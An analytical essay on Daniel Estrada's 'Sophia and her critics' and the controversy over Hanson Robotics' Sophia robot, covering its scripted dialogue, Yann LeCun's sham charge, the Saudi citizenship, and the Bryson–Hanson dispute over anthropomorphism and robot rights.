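# Daniel Estrada's "Sophia and her critics" and the dispute over the Sophia robot

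## The robot, the philosopher and the essay

The philosopher Daniel Estrada published the essay "Sophia and her critics" on the blogging site Medium on 18 June 2018. It is about Sophia, a humanoid robot that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics first switched on in 2016. Within two years the robot had become an international celebrity, and some prominent AI researchers were calling it a sham. According to descriptions of the essay, Estrada defends discussing Sophia seriously, on the ground that such dismissals show a bias about the standing of machines. This account is based on Estrada's academic papers and other people's reports, not on the text of the essay.

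Estrada's later work gives some idea of what the essay covers. In *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, Estrada (2020) refers readers to it for a public debate about robots between David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, and the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson. He notes that the debate was largely about anthropomorphism, which means seeing human traits in things that are not human, or designing things to invite this. He also cites the essay alongside Alan Turing's 1947 plea for "fair play" towards machines, but he may have meant to cite a conference paper from the same year as the essay, in which he discusses the plea at length.

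### How Sophia worked

Sophia is a social robot, built to hold people's attention and talk with them. Hanson is an artist by training who once worked for Disney. Michael Greshko reported in National Geographic (*Meet Sophia, the Robot That Looks Almost Human*, 2018) that Hanson modelled the robot partly on the actress Audrey Hepburn and partly on his own wife. The company calls the robot "she"; journalists have used both "she" and "it".

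Thomas Riccio's *Sophia Robot* (2021) gives the fullest description of the machinery. Riccio is a theatre director who began scripting characters for Hanson's robots in 2005 and was the company's creative director from 2018 to early 2019, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. He counts more than thirty small motors, many attached to the inside of the face, where they move a soft patented polymer called Frubber. The polymer needs little power to stretch and crease, which makes fine expressions possible. The motors and computers run hot, so the clear plastic skull has holes to let the heat out, and Sophia risks shutting down if it wears a wig for long.

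According to Riccio, a conversation with Sophia went roughly as follows. Cameras in the robot's eyes and chest detected and tracked a face, while software compared it with stored faces (about thirty as of 2019). If the software found a match, Sophia greeted the person by name. When the person spoke, Sophia sent the recording over the internet to Google's speech recognition service, which returned lowercase text without punctuation. A dialogue program searched the text for keywords and picked a reply from a database that human writers had filled. This took a few seconds, during which the robot moved its head, face and hands in programmed ways so that it looked as if it were thinking.

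The weak point was usually the transcription, which failed on long sentences and accents. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who was Hanson Robotics' chief scientist, recalled in AI Podcast Clips' *Sophia is not AGI* that no system of the time could cope with Hong Kong accents, so "the robot always sounded stupid". The writers planned for this by giving Sophia stock lines to fall back on and a backstory as an innocent who was only a few years old and still learning. Technical failures could then pass for childish mistakes, which Riccio observes won the robot sympathy.

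In November 2017 the news site Quartz described three configurations of Sophia's software, based on an interview with Goertzel. In the first, Sophia was a research platform without witty lines that could answer simple questions about its surroundings, such as whom it was looking at or whether a door was open. In the second, it recited a preloaded speech, and machine learning matched its pauses and facial expressions to the words. In the third, it was a chatbot that chose among pre-written responses based on what the other person had said, with some material drawn from the internet. Goertzel's list, which Riccio reproduces, connects the research work with OpenCog, a system still mostly in development that its developers hoped would one day support general reasoning.

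The public rarely saw the research version of Sophia. Riccio reports that at first about 90 per cent of the robot's events were scripted, and that it later moved between script and chatbot. In the month before Estrada's essay, Greshko similarly described a robot that used prewritten trees of responses with journalists and gave speeches much like the mechanical Abraham Lincoln at Disney World. Riccio's defence is that people work from scripts too, since a professor has one manner in the classroom and another with friends. The comparison is fair for behaviour, but it leaves out the professor's understanding of the lecture, which is what critics said the robot lacked.

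The engineering was still not trivial. Greshko mentions neural networks that judged a speaker's emotion from face and voice, and software that let Sophia mirror a person's posture. Experts who had read the robot's published code agreed with Quartz's summary, "a chatbot with a face". But one of them, Andrew Spielberg, then a doctoral student at MIT, thought that getting so many human-like parts to work together was a contribution, even though other groups had built each part better. At the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2017, a Business Insider journalist asked Sophia some unplanned questions. The write-up, which the World Economic Forum (2017) also published, described answers that ranged from impressive to nonsensical, and eyebrows and eyelids that tended to move independently of each other.

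Sophia is still mainly a performer and a demonstration. Hanson Robotics presents the robot as a framework for research and a way to explore service and entertainment uses. When D'Youville University, in Buffalo, New York, held its graduation ceremony in 2024, Sophia was the speaker, and a student leader interviewed the robot in place of a conventional speech.

### What the company said about it

On *The Tonight Show*, Hanson made the claim that critics quoted most often. When the host, Jimmy Fallon, asked in a half-whisper whether the robot was "basically alive", Hanson answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." He had just told Fallon, in earnest, that Sophia used artificial intelligence to see people, understand conversation and form relationships. The "basically alive" remark could have been a showman playing along with a joke on a comedy programme, but the claim that Sophia understood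 conversation is harder to excuse. Goertzel said that in chatbot mode, which Quartz thought was probably running that night, Sophia was piecing phrases together to suit the context, "but she doesn't understand everything she's saying."

In UN News' *A robot's 'father' discusses progress in artificial intelligence* (2017), Hanson predicted uses for the robot in education, factories, and search and rescue, where a robot like Sophia could go in to comfort the injured. Inside the company, he argued for deliberately mixing fact and fiction. Riccio quotes him as saying that a Sophia which showed only today's robotics could not "deliver the truth", and that the robot should be both real and a work of "aspirational fiction". The company's website also describes Sophia as partly a science fiction character and partly real science. This is a candid admission, but the company wrote it in the first person,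 as if the robot were making it.

The company told the magazine of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2018) that its business model centred on renting, leasing and maintaining its robots, so attention was worth money to it. That doesn't show that any particular statement was insincere.

Goertzel's account was consistently more modest. He told Quartz that the well-known product closest to Sophia's dialogue system was Apple's voice assistant, Siri, and that real AI research in the robot was "mixed up with a lot of theatrically-oriented stuff". In Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*, he said he had never pretended that Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. In the 2020 podcast, he said that Sophia had a lot of AI but no AGI, or artificial general intelligence, the kind of versatile ability that people have. He added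 that he had not agreed with everything Hanson said about the robot and had pressed the company to be more open about how it worked. Goertzel had reason to promote Sophia, since he and Hanson co-founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services, and intended the robot to be one of its public faces. He played down its abilities anyway, which makes his description the safer guide.

### Estrada's work on Turing and robot rights

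Estrada is a philosopher of technology who taught at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. He had been writing about machines and minds for some years before Sophia appeared in public. His *Rethinking machines*, written at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, dates from 2014. He has also been open about being a partisan, and in the 2020 paper he describes his interest in the social status of artificial agents as a "scholar-activist project".

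*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (Estrada, 2018) is the best guide to Estrada's thinking in the year of the essay. The paper starts from a lecture that Alan Turing gave to the London Mathematical Society in 1947. Turing imagined a critic who pointed out that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every provable formula from every unprovable one, while a human mathematician could keep looking for new methods. Turing replied that the mathematician would make blunders and get another chance, whereas the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy", and he asked for fair play. Estrada reads this as a complaint about a double standard and derives the principle that people should judge a machine by the standards they use for a human doing the same task.

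He then rereads Turing's more famous proposal of 1950, the test in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Estrada thinks the test works more like a screen in front of the candidate, keeping the judge's prejudice against machines out of the result. Most commentators have instead treated it as a benchmark for intelligence and found it inadequate, because a machine might imitate a person without being intelligent. Estrada cautions that calling a standard unfair does not imply that the machine can think.

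The last part of the paper turns to robot rights, the moral or legal protections owed to robots themselves and not only to their owners. Earlier writers had usually tied such rights to personhood, and so to abilities like telling right from wrong. Estrada accepts the consensus that robots have no such abilities and won't have them soon. But he denies that this settles the question, because robots were already working among people in public places and somebody had to decide how others could treat them. By 2020 he was using the term "human supremacy" for the view he opposed, that public policy should systematically put human interests above all others.

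### Three questions that ran together

People who argued about Sophia were often answering different questions. Some asked whether the robot was intelligent, others whether Hanson Robotics and the press had misled the public, and others whether Sophia had any moral standing. Something has moral standing if it counts in its own right when others decide how to act. Most people think a dog has moral standing and a parked car doesn't, since scratching the car wrongs its owner rather than the car.

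There was less disagreement about Sophia's intelligence than the tone of the quarrel suggested. Sophia's chief scientist said that the robot lacked general intelligence and only partly understood its own words. The remaining dispute was over how much credit to give its narrower abilities, such as recognising faces, and the work of combining them.

The robot's abilities don't settle whether the public was misled, because that depends on what people believed about it. A ventriloquist's dummy has no abilities, yet it deceives nobody who knows what a ventriloquist does. Kriti Sharma raised the charge early, in a 2017 Fortune commentary titled "We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot". Sharma complained that sensational robots made life harder for everyone, and wanted effort to go into AI that solved practical problems. The company's reply, as Goertzel later gave it in the podcast, was that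 it had publicly explained how Sophia worked and that this made little difference. He remembered Hanson saying, "You can tell people exactly how it's working and they won't care."

Goertzel supported this with a story. Some years earlier, visitors in Austin had talked with a robot replica of the novelist Philip K. Dick while a man in the next room secretly supplied its words. The team later introduced the visitors to the man, but they still believed that they had in some sense spoken to Dick. This is thin evidence, because it is an anecdote about a handful of people, told by someone with an interest in its moral. But others have described milder versions of the effect. Giulio Di Sturco, who photographed Sophia for National Geographic, told Greshko that he caught himself speaking to the robot and had to remind himself what it was. Goertzel admitted that over three or four minutes even he could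 not tell which of the three programs was running. If people find it that hard to stop anthropomorphizing robots, a company may not meet its duty to its audience just by publishing an explanation, and a remark like "basically alive" does more harm than it would if listeners could easily correct for it.

Moral standing is a separate question. To conclude that nobody could owe Sophia anything because it understands nothing, one needs a further premise, that only beings with minds can be owed something. Much of the literature on robot rights rests on roughly that premise. Estrada complains that it is "overwhelmingly preoccupied" with whether robots have inner states like ours, and he looks instead at the part that machines already play in social life. Deception about Sophia's abilities doesn't settle its moral standing either. If a circus lied about what its elephant could do, the audience would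 have a grievance, but what people owed the elephant would not change.

The same separation limits how much a charge of bias supports Estrada's side. If he is right that critics held Sophia to a standard they would never apply to a person, or to a less glamorous machine, then the critics were at fault. But by his own account of fair play, this would not show that Sophia could think, and its moral standing would still need a separate argument.

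### From the debut to the essay

Estrada entered the quarrel late, after most of the events that fed it:

- February 2016: Hanson Robotics switches Sophia on in its laboratory in Hong Kong.
- March 2016: Sophia makes its public debut at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas.
- October 2016: the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcasts an interview with the robot.
- 11 October 2017: Sophia appears at the United Nations and exchanges a few words with the Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed.
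- 25 October 2017: Saudi Arabia announces that it is granting Sophia citizenship.
- November 2017: the United Nations Development Programme names Sophia its first Innovation Champion for Asia and the Pacific.
- January 2018: Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, attacks the robot and the journalists who interview it.
- June 2018: Bryson and Hanson debate at CogX, a technology conference in London, and on 18 June Estrada publishes "Sophia and her critics".

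## Yann LeCun's charge that Sophia was a sham

In December 2017 Business Insider published an interview with Sophia. On 4 January 2018 Facebook's Yann LeCun shared it on Twitter with the comment, "This is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic." He proposed calling it "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI", and told Business Insider that it was "complicit in this scam". He became the best-known critic to call Sophia a sham. Estrada's papers of 2018 and 2020 do not discuss LeCun, so it is uncertain whether Estrada had him in mind when writing "Sophia and her critics".

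All three nicknames suggest a show with little behind it. "Wizard-of-Oz" also suggests a hidden operator. The Philip K. Dick robot in Austin had one, but according to the company, a program rather than a person chose Sophia's replies.

### Goertzel's reply and the "hurt" tweet

LeCun did not respond when Business Insider asked him to elaborate. Goertzel thought the hostility came from people in the technology world who were jealous of the attention Sophia got. He also accused Facebook of using machine learning to push Russian fake news on everyone and make them vote for Donald Trump. Business Insider called this something of an exaggeration, since Facebook had estimated that 150 million Americans saw such misinformation, not everyone, and seeing it did not force them to vote for Trump. Facebook's conduct also has no bearing on whether Sophia's makers misled people.

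Goertzel had a better argument about the word "real". He said that nobody, including Facebook and Google, had built human-level AI, and that they all had narrow AI, meaning systems that handle particular tasks. He objected that LeCun was "exalting certain forms of narrow AI" while denying that Sophia's kind was AI at all. Some of Sophia's components did count as AI, such as the neural networks that judged emotion. In The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017), he called the way Sophia combined perception, action and dialogue "absolutely cutting-edge", and National Geographic reported that the makers considered its expressiveness alone a major feat. But LeCun was reacting to an interview, and most of what Sophia said in interviews was pre-written. Sophia's makers had also given the robot a face and a Twitter account, which Facebook had not done with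 its news-ranking software.

Within days, Sophia's Twitter account replied to LeCun. The tweet described the robot as "a bit hurt" by his remarks and still learning from new experiences, and added, "I do not pretend to be who I am not." The Verge's *Facebook's head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* pointed out that a human had written this while pretending to be a robot. LeCun answered on Facebook on 17 January. He blamed "the (human) puppeteers behind Sophia" and wrote that the comments would be good fun if they did not show how many people were being deceived. He wrote that the robot "has no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says."

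As proof of the deception, LeCun quoted a fan who had told Sophia not to take his remarks personally and added, "I love you, Sophia." GearBrain reproduced the message in *Sophia the robot is a scam and a 'bulls**t puppet'* and said LeCun had a point. The Verge found another user asking whether Sophia or somebody at Hanson Robotics wrote the tweets. Two messages are little evidence that people were fooled. The fan may have been playing along, and the other user was only unsure.

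Goertzel had given better evidence in an interview with The Verge two months earlier. He said, without giving a source, that half the public now thought human-level AI had arrived, and that he considered this a "smaller error" than thinking it would never come. He also said that a "beautiful smiling robot face" made people feel such AI might be near in a way that a description of his logic software never could, and that worldwide publicity had obvious benefits for a startup. So the company's chief scientist knew that the robot encouraged a false belief, called the result "not ideal", and still saw advantages in it. That does not amount to a plan to deceive, but it is hard to call the public's confusion an accident.

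### What LeCun did and did not claim

LeCun claimed that Hanson Robotics and the press were misleading the public and that the robot understood nothing. He had good grounds for his charge against the company, but the word "complicit" was too harsh for the press as a whole. The November interview that the World Economic Forum republished included the statement "Clearly, Sophia isn't perfect", along with an argument that the robot's lack of sophistication wasn't the point. Business Insider then published a full report on LeCun's attack. He and Goertzel held similar views on the robot's understanding. Goertzel had said that Sophia did not understand everything it was saying, and LeCun said that it understood none of it.

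Neither claim implies anything about how to treat such a machine, or whether it is worth discussing. In the 2020 paper, Estrada answers a related argument by Joanna Bryson and a co-author, who held that people identify with machines partly because they overestimate them. He replies that fans of a weak sports team may be absurdly hopeful about a match, but that this doesn't show they are wrong to support the team. The comparison only partly fits the fan who loved Sophia, because a supporter who overrates the team still knows what a team is, while someone who comforts a robot for its hurt feelings may be attached to something that doesn't exist.

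Other critics did question whether the discussion was worthwhile. The AI practitioner Rachel Lomasky was milder than LeCun about the robot. In *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives*, published in Cato Unbound, she wrote that "Sophia isn't fake, but she is definitely demoware", meaning software built for showing off. She thought it was hard to draw many conclusions from demoware and far too early to make policy for AI. In the same issue, the law professor Ryan Calo argued that the West did not need a serious conversation about AI rights and should look at what algorithms were already doing to human rights. Calo comes closer than LeCun to the attitude that Estrada's essay reportedly opposes, but his argument is about priorities and doesn't require any prejudice against machines.

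### Turing's plea for fair play

Estrada's closest thing to a reply is his 2018 paper on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. He probably wrote it before LeCun's tweet, since it has a 2017 copyright notice. Because the paper doesn't mention Sophia, readers have to infer how it applies to the robot.

The paper quotes at length from the 1947 lecture in which Turing asked for fair play for machines. Turing imagines a critic who objects that any machine given a certain logical task must sometimes fail to answer. He replies that the machine could guess, so that it sometimes gives a wrong answer instead of no answer, just as mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods. The theorem behind the objection, which Turing sums up as "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," only limits machines that never make mistakes.

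Turing then turns to training, which matters more for a scripted robot. He compares a mathematician's years of training to putting "instruction tables", or programs, into a machine. He thinks it unreasonable to expect a machine to build up many of these by itself, because people don't do so either: "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge". He also wants machines to have contact with people so that they can adapt to human standards, and he suggests starting with chess.

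Estrada calls the double standard he finds in this passage unfair, other things equal. One could object that other things are not equal, because machines differ from people. Estrada answers with an argument he attributes to Turing: the brain is a machine that thinks, and a digital computer can do the work of any other machine, so a digital computer can think, and no essential difference justifies separate standards.

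Estrada calls this argument sound, but many philosophers would dispute its first premise. Even if they are wrong, the argument shows only that some program could think. It doesn't show that Sophia's program, which searched a transcript for keywords, could do so. Turing's point about training has a similar limit. A machine can think even if people supplied its knowledge, but a trained mathematician can apply what she was taught to a problem she has never seen, while Sophia's database could only return lines that writers had stored.

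Estrada then applies the principle to Turing's 1950 imitation game, which he reads as a guard against prejudice rather than a benchmark. People ordinarily judge one another's intelligence by talking, so talking is a fair standard for machines too. Hiding the machine keeps the judge from applying a stricter standard after learning what it is. On this reading, interrogators should be no more hostile to a machine than to a person. Estrada also observes that people seldom worry that another human is merely imitating conversation, so a judge who raises this worry about a machine may be holding it to a different standard.

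Turing hid the machine so that its appearance couldn't count against it, but Hanson Robotics gave Sophia a human face, which by Goertzel's own account made people think better of its AI. Anthropomorphism is also a bias, and hiding the robot would have removed it along with the prejudice against machines. In a typed conversation, judges wouldn't have seen Sophia's smile or the head movements that made its pauses look like thought. Judges who followed Estrada's procedure would probably have thought less of Sophia than television audiences did.

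### Two scripted speeches

Goertzel said that Sophia used a pre-programmed script when it spoke at the United Nations, but a script alone does not make the performance a sham. A critic who objects only to the script is holding the robot to a rule that most politicians would fail. Nobody calls a government minister a fraud for giving a speech that somebody else wrote. The audience judges her on whether she speaks clearly, keeps their attention and suits her manner to the words, and fair play requires judging Sophia the same way.

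The audience can find out whether the minister understands her speech by asking questions. If she replied with stock lines that happened to share a word with each question, journalists would conclude that she hadn't mastered her subject. They are entitled to conclude the same about Sophia on the same grounds. If the minister's staff had advertised the speech as improvised, they would have misled people, and the same standard applies to Sophia's staff.

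Before the minister has answered any questions, most listeners assume that she understands her speech, but they don't assume this of the robot. Estrada's remark about imitation suggests that this is a double standard. It could also be one standard applied to different evidence. Listeners know that adults who speak fluently nearly always understand what they are saying. They would drop the assumption if they found out that the minister had learned the speech by ear in a language she did not speak. People who know how Sophia's software worked have learned something similar about the robot, so they can doubt its understanding without holding it to a stricter standard.

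The "hurt" tweet is harder to defend than the speech. Ghostwriting alone is acceptable, since celebrities have staff who write for them. But a celebrity can read the message and agree with it or have it taken down, and it is supposed to express something she thinks or feels. By Goertzel's description of the software, Sophia could do none of this, and nobody had given a reason to believe she had the feelings in the tweet. LeCun was right to complain by the standard people apply to a publicist.

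### Whether the critics were biased

Estrada's concessions narrow the accusation further. He grants that unfair treatment doesn't prove a machine can think. He also accepts that different standards are sometimes reasonable, and gives the example of driverless cars, which people may expect to be safer than human drivers. He says that calling this a failure of fair play points out that two standards are in use, without implying that the difference is unethical or needs correcting. A case against one of Sophia's critics would therefore have to show that the critic judged Sophia more strictly than a person and had no good reason to.

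LeCun can reply that he was mostly criticizing the puppeteers and the outlet, not the machine. He complained on behalf of the people they had misled, and he even called the puppet "mechanically sophisticated". Criticizing people for misrepresenting a machine isn't prejudice against the machine. This reply seems right to me about the deception, so the accusation of bias fails against the main part of what LeCun wrote.

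Estrada's criticism has more force against what LeCun wrote about the robot itself. "It's not hurt. It's a puppet" is true as a reply to the tweet, but a reader could easily take it to settle every question about how people should treat robots, and Estrada would resist that conclusion. In the 2020 paper, he credits Turing with directing attention away from what a machine experiences and towards its social performances, including people's reactions to them. A critic who refuses to consider those reactions because the machine has no feelings has assumed that only feelings matter. That assumption is a mistake in the argument, but it doesn't by itself show bias.

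The word "bias" also has a drawback, because it brings to mind wrongs done to people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality for AI, warns that equating AI with oppressed humans risks trivializing the achievement of human rights and overlooks the difference between sentience and simulation. Estrada says in 2020 that he is not comparing the experiences of machines with those of oppressed groups, and Turing's plea does not depend on such a comparison, since he asked for a machine's work to be marked accurately. LeCun's complaint about canned dialogue no longer fits the leading conversational machines of 2026, which compose their own answers and solve problems nobody scripted. His objection to the tweet still applies, because a machine can produce the words "I am hurt" whether or not it feels anything.

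## The Saudi citizenship and the debate between Bryson and Hanson

On 25 October 2017, Sophia spoke at the Future Investment Initiative, an investors' conference in Riyadh, and said that it was always happy to be around smart people who were also "rich and powerful". GBH's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017) reported that the CNBC host Andrew Ross Sorkin then awarded the robot Saudi citizenship and that the crowd applauded. Sophia replied that it was "very honored and proud for this unique distinction". The Saudi ministry of culture and information issued a press release the same day, and an official Twitter account asked people to "welcome the newest Saudi".

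### What Saudi Arabia granted

The announcement did not specify which rights Sophia had gained. Two weeks later, Katznelson wrote in *AI Citizen Sophia and Legal Status* that the details had still not appeared and that this had raised suspicions of a publicity stunt.

Citizenship normally presupposes legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Companies have a limited form of it that lets them own property, sign contracts and be sued, but not vote. Some countries have extended other forms to rivers and temples. Since the rights and duties differ from one form to another, calling a robot a citizen means little until somebody specifies which ones it has and who will exercise the rights on its behalf.

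Ben Goertzel, whom Katznelson quotes, admitted that Sophia was "not yet capable of understanding the world" as well as human citizenship would ordinarily require. Limited understanding can't be the whole problem, because newborn babies are citizens and understand very little. But a baby has interests of its own, which a parent or guardian can represent, and nobody had shown that Sophia had any interests apart from those of Hanson Robotics.

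The official tweet didn't qualify the word "citizenship", but other descriptions were more modest. *Saudi Arabia Grants First Ever Citizenship to a Robot*, in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, called the award a "symbolic display" for Neom, the new city the kingdom was planning. The newspaper is Saudi-owned, so this was hardly a hostile description. The Verge called the citizenship "honorary", and so did Joanna Bryson. Some later accounts nevertheless say Sophia became the first robot with legal personhood in any country. The announcement doesn't support this, and nobody seems to have identified a case where the citizenship changed how a court or an official treated the robot or its owners.

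### The objections

Many critics compared Sophia's rights with those of people living in Saudi Arabia. A Washington Post analysis, which the South China Morning Post ran as *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to Hong Kong robot Sophia*, put the robot's rights "ahead of real women and foreign workers" in its headline. The kingdom had announced only a month before granting the citizenship that it would let women drive. A 2018 opinion piece in Quartz noted that women still needed a male guardian to make financial and legal decisions, and called it insulting that Sophia proposed to campaign for their rights.

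The objection that Saudi Arabia gave Sophia more rights than women is weaker if the citizenship was empty. The Next Web's *Saudi Arabia was wrong to give citizenship to a robot* (2017) observed that Sophia wouldn't have to wear a burqa, but neither does a shop mannequin, and nobody concludes that a mannequin has more rights than a woman. Critics can't say both that Saudi Arabia gave Sophia nothing and that it gave Sophia more than it gave women. They can still complain that a government handed out the title of citizen for show while denying female citizens many of the rights that should come with it.

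Others thought the award devalued citizenship for everyone. The Quartz piece argued that nobody really treated Sophia as a fellow citizen, and that people who got used to withholding compassion from one nominal citizen might withhold it from others too. It offered no evidence for this, and the effect seems unlikely when everyone can see that Sophia is a machine. Hussein Abbass, a professor who works on making autonomous systems trustworthy, had a more practical worry. In Robohub's *Three concerns about granting citizenship to robot Sophia* (2017), he called the grant a declaration of trust in a technology that had not yet earned it.

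The commercial objection has the best support. Saudi Arabia announced Sophia's citizenship in front of investors, around the time it committed 500 billion dollars to a city powered by robotics and renewable energy. The Next Web complained that no country should use citizenship as a "marketing ploy to lure investors", and the British Council, in a friendly profile of the robot, described the announcement as careful marketing. The philosophers Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh have studied Sophia's world tour as "political choreography". According to Tampere University's *AI politics behind the Sophia robot's media performance*, they argue that the spectacle served the technology industry and the governments promoting it.

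In Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018), the law professor Ryan Calo advised readers to "note the ugly irony and move on", and called "state-imposed animism" the least helpful way to steer AI towards human flourishing. He admitted that he had once been tempted by similar ideas and had imagined giving machines the rights that the law already gives to corporations and ships.

### Bryson's objection and the CogX debate

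Bryson, then at the University of Bath, told the journalist James Vincent that the award was "obviously bullshit" in The Verge's *Pretending to give a robot citizenship helps no one* (2017). She said it presented people with "a supposed equal you can turn on and off", and asked how it would affect them to think they could buy a citizen.

Bryson also argued that even if a robot could be conscious, nobody needed to build one that was, so there was no need to create a being with a claim to citizenship. She added that legal personhood for AI would in practice have little to do with humanoid robots and would let companies "pass off both legal and tax liability" to artificial entities. Such personhood was under debate in 2017 because the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused.

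Bryson also thought it telling that the offer came from a country with Saudi Arabia's human rights record. Vincent took her to mean that disrespect for human rights goes with an interest in robot rights. One country is weak evidence of that, especially since Saudi Arabia also had an investment conference to promote.

Beth Singler, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, was more relaxed. She told Vincent that society would have to debate robot rights because robots would eventually ask for them, and that adding such a request to a robot's script would already be "remarkably easy". If so, the request alone is not evidence that the robot wants anything.

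Estrada writes that Bryson's remark "earned a public debate" with David Hanson at CogX in June 2018. The organisers first billed it as Bryson against Sophia. Bryson objected on social media, and Hanson agreed to take the robot's place. Estrada cites "Sophia and her critics" for this account, but he doesn't say in his paper who argued what about anthropomorphism.

Independent accounts of the debate are hard to find, so the speakers' positions here come from what they said elsewhere. Hanson told WIPO that September that his company's mission was to develop "intelligent and empathetic robots". An expressive face is obviously useful on a robot meant to comfort people. Bryson gave a keynote lecture that year called *The Moral, Legal, and Economic Hazard of Anthropomorphising Robots and AI*. In 2010 she had also helped write a set of principles for Britain's research councils, one of which is that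 nobody should use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users.

Five months after CogX, the organisers of the World AI Show in Mauritius invited Bryson to speak at an event where Sophia was to give a keynote. Bryson (2018) recounts in *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically* that she first refused to support "this kind of fraud", then offered to come on two conditions. The organisers would have to say who had written Sophia's speech, and one of the robot's programmers would have to sit on the panel and answer questions. In the end the travel kept her from going, but she heard that the organisers had told the audience the speech was completely scripted. They had also introduced Sophia as a Saudi citizen, which Bryson called false.

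These conditions explain her objection at CogX better than a dislike of robots on stage would. She likes puppets, and she later appeared with Sophia at a banking event whose organisers admitted to scripting it. She also thought critics talked too much about puppets, because the word would fit AI less well as the technology improved. Her question about who controls the machine would still apply to a robot that wrote its own speeches.

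### Bryson's view of robots

Bryson's best-known statement on the subject is the book chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), which argues that people should build, market and legally treat robots as "servants you own". She reasons that because people design robots and choose their goals, a robot would mind being frustrated or ill-treated only if somebody had built it to mind. She concludes that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners have no obligations. A robot's memory should be backed up off-site and its body should be mass-produced, so that nobody would hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a fire. Where possible, it also shouldn't look human.

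The other half of the chapter covers what people lose when they treat machines as persons. In the 1990s Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function, and well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be wrong to unplug it. She worries that people, who have "only a finite amount of time and attention" for relationships, may spend it on machines, although she allows that attachment to a robot could do some isolated people good. She also worries about institutions that shed responsibility. When a train skips an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or call a taxi, and the railway has in effect reduced its duty to what its machines can do.

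Estrada says that Bryson later apologised for the word "slave". The post he cites, *Clones should not be slaves* (Bryson, 2015), reads more like an explanation. Bryson had assumed everyone agreed that humans could not be slaves, so she expected the word to stress that robots were not human. She came to see that nobody can use it "without invoking its human history", and she stopped using the line in talks. In a 2021 update, she conceded that the metaphor might now seem insane and pointed out that electrical engineers had long used similar language.

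In an earlier update, from 2016, Bryson agreed that nobody should own a "moral subject", and inferred that people shouldn't manufacture any. She therefore leaves open the possibility that a machine could have moral standing. Her case for ownership covers only robots that lack the traits that would give them that standing, and she thinks builders can and should leave those traits out.

### Estrada's criticism

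In his 2020 paper, Estrada uses Bryson as his main example of human supremacy, the policy of putting human interests first. He borrowed the term from animal advocates. He stresses that her views are mainstream and that he chose her because she states them clearly.

He traces them to a conference paper that Bryson wrote with Phil Kime in 1998. They argued that ethics evolved to hold societies together and works through empathy. People identify with their families, then with neighbours and others like them, and feel obligations in roughly that order. Bryson and Kime thought extending this to machines was a mistake.

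Estrada thinks identification is so inconsistent that he doubts it could support a moral system. People can hate a group and still be friends with one of its members. But if obligation does rest on identification, people would seem to have at least some obligations to machines, because they do identify with them. Bryson and Kime's reply that people overestimate machines doesn't answer this, as Estrada's comparison with sports fans was meant to show. If social cohesion is what matters, he says, researchers should find out whether empathy with machines makes a society more or less stable. This is a good objection to the 1998 theory, but it doesn't much weaken the later chapter, because Bryson's claims there about wasted time and lost responsibility would hold even if identification had nothing to do with obligation.

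Estrada also disputes the idea that concern for machines competes with concern for people. Bryson and Kime had compared AI with fine art, and pointed out that the resources spent on looking after the Mona Lisa could go to people in need. Estrada answers that public art may well make a society more cohesive and empathetic. He is right that caring about one thing doesn't always leave less care for another, but someone who spends an evening with a robot can't spend it with a friend. Whether that is a loss depends on whether they had a friend to see, which is close to what Bryson herself says about isolated people.

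Estrada offers #botALLY, a community of people who made automated Twitter accounts, as an example of identification doing good. One member, Darius Kazemi, had a bot that swapped the subjects of two headlines, and the results sometimes read like transphobic insults. After other members told him, he wrote a filter. Estrada thinks that identifying closely with their bots led people like Kazemi to take more responsibility for them. But Kazemi's explanation was "I just don't want my bots doing things that I wouldn't do myself", and the community's guidelines describe a bot as an extension of its creator's will. Bryson could endorse both statements, and in her chapter she suggests that readers who dislike the servant metaphor could think of a robot as an extension of its owner instead.

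He also objects that Bryson conflates two dangers, since companies can abuse legal personhood without anybody's empathy. He is right, but Bryson had made much the same point to The Verge when she said legal personhood for AI would not be about humanoid robots. Her argument about liability still holds when the two dangers are separated.

### Sorting people from machines

Estrada's most original argument is that a policy of protecting humans while leaving machines open to any treatment could endanger people. To distinguish humans from machines, somebody has to classify humans too, "if only so they are not mistaken for robots", and whoever controls the classification can misuse it.

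He gives some real examples, all from social media. Activists in Mexico used bots to get around state censorship and spread a report on human rights abuses. A rule against bots would have silenced them too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, opposed a blanket requirement to label bots in California because it would also cover bots used for protected speech. People also already call each other bots to discredit what they say. Whatever one thinks about robots, this harms people who then have to prove they are human before anyone will listen.

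The cases support caution about how governments and platforms sort human accounts from bots, but they don't support giving up the distinction. Estrada himself wants to keep human rights as a practical tool, and officials can't apply them without some idea of who is human. Without owing bots anything, officials could reduce the danger by presuming that someone is human until there is good evidence otherwise, and by protecting a bot's message for the sake of the person behind it.

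Estrada calls the analogy with white supremacy "deliberately provocative". He also says that his case does not rest on it alone, and that "human supremacy" mostly describes a position its supporters state openly. His argument about sorting does not mention race, and its conclusion would stand without the analogy. The argument requires only that classification is sometimes wrong, that powerful institutions do much of the classifying, and that the penalty for being put in the wrong category is severe.

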